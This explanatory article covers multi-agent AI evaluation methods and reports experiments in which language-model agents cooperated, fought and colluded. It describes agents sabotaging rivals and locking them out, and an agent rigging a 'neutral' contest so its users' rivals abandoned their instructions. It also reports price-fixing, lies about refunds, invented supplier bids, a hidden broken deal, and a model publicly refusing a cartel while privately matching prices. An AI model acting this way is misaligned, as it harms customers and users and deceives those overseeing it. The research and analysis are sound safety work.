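1. Choose the test partners before training and keep them out of it. They should include other developers' agents, fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat and constant defection, and people if the agent will meet them. A second set, used only once at the end, guards against the overtuning seen in the Concordia contest.
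2. Freeze the agent and train a new one to earn as much as possible against it, as Piche and colleagues did. Exploits can take a while to appear, so a short attack proves little.
3. Test the agent in mixed groups, as a lone visitor, as half of the group and as the majority.
4. Repeat the training with several random seeds, and report the worst results as well as the average. Five separately trained agents give 20 cross-play pairings in a two-player game, counting each order of play. One bad run can matter a great deal: removing the worst of Hu and colleagues' 12 Other-Play agents raised average cross-play from 15.32 to 18.28.
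5. Report the payoffs of the agent and its partners separately, because a high score may come from exploiting them.

Simple baselines should go through the same steps, since they beat many of the Concordia agents and both Llama models in the goal-sharing task. Agents should see as many past rounds as they would in the intended use, because long records often make language models less cooperative.

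Tests with people need a comparable test without them. *Cooperate to Compete* (2026) recorded 82 matches of a conquest game, each with one person and three language-model agents, then ran matches with only language models from the same starting positions. Using the same positions prevents a lucky start from being mistaken for a difference between people and models.

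## Cooperation, conflict and collusion in long tasks

In a matrix game, each agent has a few possible actions, and the designer knows which is cooperative. Language models now work for hours on shared projects, where an agent takes thousands of actions and can affect the others in ways nobody listed in advance. Results from small games may not carry over to such work. The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), which describes groups of Claude models that shared a goal, had incompatible goals, or competed as sellers. These settings roughly match the three failures of miscoordination, conflict and collusion.

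### Searching for software flaws together

Anthropic had 45 agents look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. All of them had the same instructions and could post to a shared forum. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were new and real. For comparison, other agents worked alone, each on an assigned part of the projects' core code. These are the results for Claude Mythos Preview (tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes):

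| | Separate agents | Coordinating group |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 21 | 266 |
| Tokens used | 6.5 million | 27 million |
| Tokens per flaw | About 310,000 | About 100,000 |
| Where they looked | Assigned core code | Anywhere in the projects |

About half of the flaws the group found were outside the core code, where the separate agents had no instructions to look. Within the core code, Anthropic judges that the two approaches used a similar number of tokens per flaw. Even if all 27 million of the group's tokens are counted toward the core flaws, the group used about 200,000 tokens per flaw, less than the separate agents' 310,000. But the separate agents found only 21 flaws, so this gap could be due to chance.

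The experiment doesn't show that communication made the agents better at finding flaws, because the group could also choose where to look and used four times as many tokens. Isolating the effect of communication would require another set of agents with the same freedom and token budget but no forum. Agents in the group built their own tools and specialised in certain kinds of flaw, but Anthropic observed this without testing how much it helped. The group also missed 9 of the 21 flaws that the separate agents found, so a developer may want to use both methods.

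Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 has a cleaner comparison, because single agents and teams worked on the same problems. On two tests, the teams mainly saved time. The first test had 1,266 questions about facts that are hard to find on the web. A team of five agents scored 85.4% and a single agent 84.3%, a difference of about 14 questions. The team took a fifth of the estimated time but used more tokens. It saved no time on the easiest questions and was typically about three times as fast on the hardest. In the second test, agents had to rebuild a program from its documentation and a compiled copy. A team of three reached a score of 0.6 about 1.8 times as fast as a single agent, but their scores had converged by the end.

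### When agents build on one another's work

Searching for flaws is an easy test of coordination because an agent that misses a flaw doesn't spoil the other agents' work. Anthropic also had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. Agents submitted changes as pull requests, which are proposals to merge new code into the shared version.

With 80 agents, groups running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests but merged few of them, often because the changes clashed. Groups running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs. However, they avoided clashes mainly by dividing up the files, so the typical agent rarely worked on another agent's code. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with substantial work on shared files.

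All of the games were bad, with confusing interfaces and a pace that didn't suit human players. Like the cooperation rate in a matrix game, the merge rate therefore measures how smoothly agents worked together but not the quality of the result. Anthropic also tried assigning roles to the agents or making one of them chief executive, but this made little difference. The choice of model mattered much more, but these models differ in too many ways to tell which part of their training was responsible.

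Copies of one model also tend to make the same choice at the same time. When 30 agents started work on an early version of the game, 18 gave their code branch the same name. This tendency can be wasteful when resources are limited. In another experiment, agents with no way to coordinate had to get jobs accepted by a system with limited capacity. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117.

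In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, the agents settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time. Near-copies therefore don't always cooperate. Anthropic describes these cases as examples and doesn't compare them with mixed groups of models, so they don't show how much of the similarity came from the shared model and how much from the shared instructions.

### Agents with incompatible instructions

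Agents can come into conflict by accident when different people give them incompatible instructions. Anthropic reproduced such a case by telling three copies of a model to each convert the same server program into a different programming language. The agents had four hours, and at the start none of them knew about the others.

The situation resembles the game of chicken. Each agent gets closest to its goal if the other two give way, but if none of them does, they keep undoing one another's work and may leave the program unusable.

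Agents running on every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage their work. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times per model and sorted the runs by how they ended:

- Force: an agent ended the conflict by locking others out.
- Passivity: all but one agent stopped taking part.
- Truce: all three agreed on a way to end the conflict.
- Unsettled: the conflict was still going on when time ran out.

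With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, whereas most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. The difference is far too large to be due to chance.

The final outcome doesn't show everything that happened during a run. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, an agent locked the others out before restoring their access and agreeing to a truce. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models usually settled within two hours, but a real service could suffer a lot of damage in that time. Anthropic points out that more capable models don't necessarily coordinate better, and they can use force sooner.

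A truce also doesn't give every user what they asked for, since the program can't end up in three languages. In many of the truces, the agents cleaned up the damage, explained the conflict and asked a person to step in. In several Mythos 5 runs, they instead held a contest to see which language ran fastest. In one, the agent working in Rust looked for a measure that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. Rust won, and the other two agents abandoned their users' instructions. The contest ended the fighting, but the agents made a decision that belonged to their users.

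The model was the only thing Anthropic varied on purpose. Anthropic suspects that models settle these conflicts better when they consider what the other agents want and know when to stop and ask a person, but it didn't test either explanation separately. One way to test the first explanation would be to warn half of the groups that other agents might have conflicting instructions. If the warning made older models reach truces much more often, their main problem would be misreading the situation rather than unwillingness to compromise.

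Every run also used copies of a single model, so the 98% is a self-play score. Copies may find it easy to agree because they propose and accept similar terms. The result doesn't show what Mythos 5 would do against another developer's agent that kept fighting.

### Price-fixing without a private channel

Agents that can reach agreements can also harm outsiders. Anthropic tested this with a Bertrand pricing game, in which sellers of the same product compete by setting prices. In the standard version, all customers buy from the cheapest seller. Suppose three sellers pay 10 for an item, charge 16 and share 300 customers equally, so each earns 600. A seller that cuts its price to 15.99 gets all 300 customers and earns 1,797. The others then have a reason to undercut it, and so on until the price is close to 10.

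Grim trigger can support a higher price, just as it supports cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. If $n$ sellers share a total profit of $\Pi$ per round, undercutting earns almost $\Pi$ once and nothing in the price war that follows. With a chance $\delta$ of another round, keeping the agreed price is at least as good when

$$\frac{\Pi/n}{1-\delta} \geq \Pi, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad \delta \geq 1-\frac{1}{n}.$$

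The threshold is 2/3 for three sellers and 7/8 for eight, so a larger cartel is harder to sustain.

Anthropic used between three and eight sellers, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the sellers had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once. One wrote in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When the researchers removed all direct communication, the sellers still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

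The researchers changed the channel deliberately, so this is good evidence that sellers don't need private messages to match prices. It is weaker evidence of how much customers lose, because sellers with equal costs also charge equal prices under fierce competition, when prices are close to cost. Anthropic calls the matching collusion but doesn't report how far the prices were above cost. Copies of one model might also pick similar prices without reacting to one another. Hiding the list from some groups would show how much of the matching depended on it.

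A marketplace operator therefore can't prevent collusion just by blocking messages between sellers. It can't hide prices either, because customers need to see them. It would have to check whether prices stay well above costs, which requires knowing what the sellers pay.

### Vending-Bench and competitive training

The experiments so far compare finished models, so they don't show how training shapes this behaviour. Some evidence on training comes from Vending-Bench 2, a test by the company Andon Labs in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year. The agent starts with $500, negotiates with suppliers by email and tries to finish with as much money as possible. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, some suppliers are adversarial, and each model's score is an average over five runs.

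In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location and can email and trade with one another. In at least one test, the instructions included a threat to shut down less profitable agents, according to the reference page *Andon Labs*. Such a threat makes cooperation harder than in an ordinary market, because an agent that benefits from a deal can still risk shutdown if its rival gains more.

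Anthropic had given Claude Opus 4.7 training that focused on business skills and on robustness against adversarial agents. It later found that this training "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty", and removed it for Opus 4.8. These are the two models' average final balances when they ran the business without AI competitors, at two settings for how much they reason:

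| Model | Maximum effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, with the training | $10,937 | $7,971 |
| Opus 4.8, without it | $2,992 | $5,787 |

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 behaved better than recent Claude models before it, which had formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, but less often, and did not do the other two. However, compared with Opus 4.7, it paid about 30 times as much to fraudulent suppliers and about twice as much to honest ones. In the Arena, it lost to both Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

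The balances at maximum effort probably exaggerate how much removing the training reduced earnings. At that setting, Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7. It therefore had to compress its record of past events more than twice as often, and Andon Labs suspects that it forgot useful information. Opus 4.8 earned 73% less than Opus 4.7 at maximum effort, but 27% less at high effort. Some of its mistakes, such as leaving its machine mostly empty, also had little to do with being exploited.

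Better behaviour didn't always come from better motives. When Opus 4.8 refused to do something unethical, its written reasoning tended to focus on the risk of punishment, whereas the older Sonnet 4.5's reasoning often included ethical reasons. An agent that refuses because it might be caught may act differently when nobody appears to be checking.

Anthropic removed the training on purpose, but Opus 4.8 also differs from Opus 4.7 in other ways, so comparing the two models can't show how much of the change in honesty or earnings came from removing this training. Measuring that would require two versions of one model that differ only in whether they received it.

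### Later models

The improvement didn't last. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the next Claude model again used deceptive negotiating tactics, such as telling a supplier about a lower offer that didn't exist. In five Arena runs, Fable 5 was the only model that proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did.

In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many messages to other agents, which gave it more chances to collude, but even per message it tried to coordinate with competitors more than twice as often as Opus 4.8.

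Counting agreements can also miss collusion. NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price-fixing in AI safety tests* describes a case in which Fable 5 refused in writing to join a cartel while privately planning to match its competitors' prices. Customers could pay as much under that plan as under an explicit deal.

Fable 5's misconduct didn't make it successful. It finished behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in the Arena and earned less than Opus 4.7 in the solo test at every effort level. Anthropic had said it was working on new training to restore business skills without the misconduct, but Fable 5 differs from Opus 4.8 in too many ways for these results to show whether any one kind of training was responsible.

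According to Anthropic's system card, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards against misuse. The same model therefore ended nearly all of its conflicts in a truce and also started the cartels. The two behaviours may draw on the same ability, since both require an agent to see that fighting is hurting everyone and propose terms that the others will accept. If so, developers who train agents to settle disputes should also test whether the agents have become more likely to fix prices.

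When Andon Labs tested Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, the model reached a record average balance of $11,182 while inventing bids from suppliers, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). TechFeed reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements in the Arena, compared with 2 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1 for Kimi K3. Opus 5 abandoned a deal with Kimi K3 and did not disclose this for a week. It also offered competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices.

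In an account quoted by Reece (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol broke a price-fixing agreement that it had proposed. All three agents were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle, and Sol suggested that none of them sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. This lowered its profit per bottle from 65 cents to 64, but made it the cheapest seller. The number of broken agreements shows whether an agent keeps its word, but it is a poor measure of harm because breaking a price-fixing deal can help the public.

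The Arena results look very different from Anthropic's own *System Card* (2026), which describes Opus 5 as the company's most aligned model so far on an automated behavioural audit. Both findings can be true because much of the audit concerns how a model treats its users and whether it helps people do harm, while the Arena tests how it treats competitors when its goal is to make money.

Newer models may behave differently again. Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, did slightly worse than Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour in the audit, according to its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026). Both models' system cards have sections on how well agents work as a team, but neither has one on Vending-Bench. A developer choosing between these models would still need to test how they treat competing agents.

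The models often wrote that they were in a simulation, and sometimes used this to justify their actions. They might be more careful with real customers, but according to TechFeed, Petersson of Andon Labs argues that nobody has established whether models distinguish simulations from real work as reliably as people distinguish video games from life.

### The trade-off between deference and conflict

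Training agents to work as a team may make them too willing to follow the group, while training them to resist exploitation may make them too willing to fight. Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026) that developers face this trade-off as they expand multi-agent training. Agents have already coordinated without permission in real incidents. OpenAI believes that training agents to take orders from a coordinating agent helped make them defer to other agents. But Anderson points out that an agent trained to resist others may also hold its current goal more firmly, which could make it harder for people to correct.

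Each kind of training could teach a bad habit. Suppose that following another agent's request gains 1 point if the request is good and loses 4 if it is bad. If a fraction $p$ of requests are good, following them all earns $p - 4(1-p) = 5p - 4$ points per request on average, so an agent that can't tell good requests from bad ones should comply only when $p$ is above 80%. In a well-run team where 95% of requests are good, training will reward an agent for always complying. In a market where half the requests are scams, it will reward the agent for always refusing. The agent trained in the team is then easy to exploit in the market, and the agent trained in the market will refuse good requests from teammates.

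The solution is to judge each request separately. Anthropic tested two aspects of this skill. In one test, an agent made decisions using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The agent had no warning that a scout might be unreliable, but it could identify the liar from contradictions between overlapping reports. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5's accuracy in choosing routes stayed near 85%, while that of the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

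The other test required agents to trust one another. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, and the facts that favoured the better one were divided among them. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other models between 17% and 36%. A single agent that had all the facts was right almost every time, so the groups' main difficulty was sharing and using what they knew.

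Making an agent generally more trusting should improve its results on the second test and worsen them on the first. Mythos 5 did best on both, which suggests that good judgement can ease the trade-off. Platforms can also help by providing reputation systems and enforceable contracts, which give agents better grounds for deciding whom to trust. But an agent that knows whom to believe may still collude, and the same underlying model started cartels in the Arena.

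No published experiment appears to test the trade-off directly. Anderson's argument relies on incidents and on comparisons between models that differ in many ways. A controlled test would take four copies of one model and train one in teamwork, one against adversarial agents, one in both ways, and one in neither. All four would then face the same tests: a group that asks the agent to drop its assigned task, a shared project with incompatible instructions, a market with dishonest suppliers, and a pricing game. If the trade-off is real, the copy trained only in teamwork should abandon its task most often and lose the most to dishonest suppliers, and the copy trained only against adversaries should fight the most over the shared project. The copy with both kinds of training would show whether an agent can learn to tell these situations apart.
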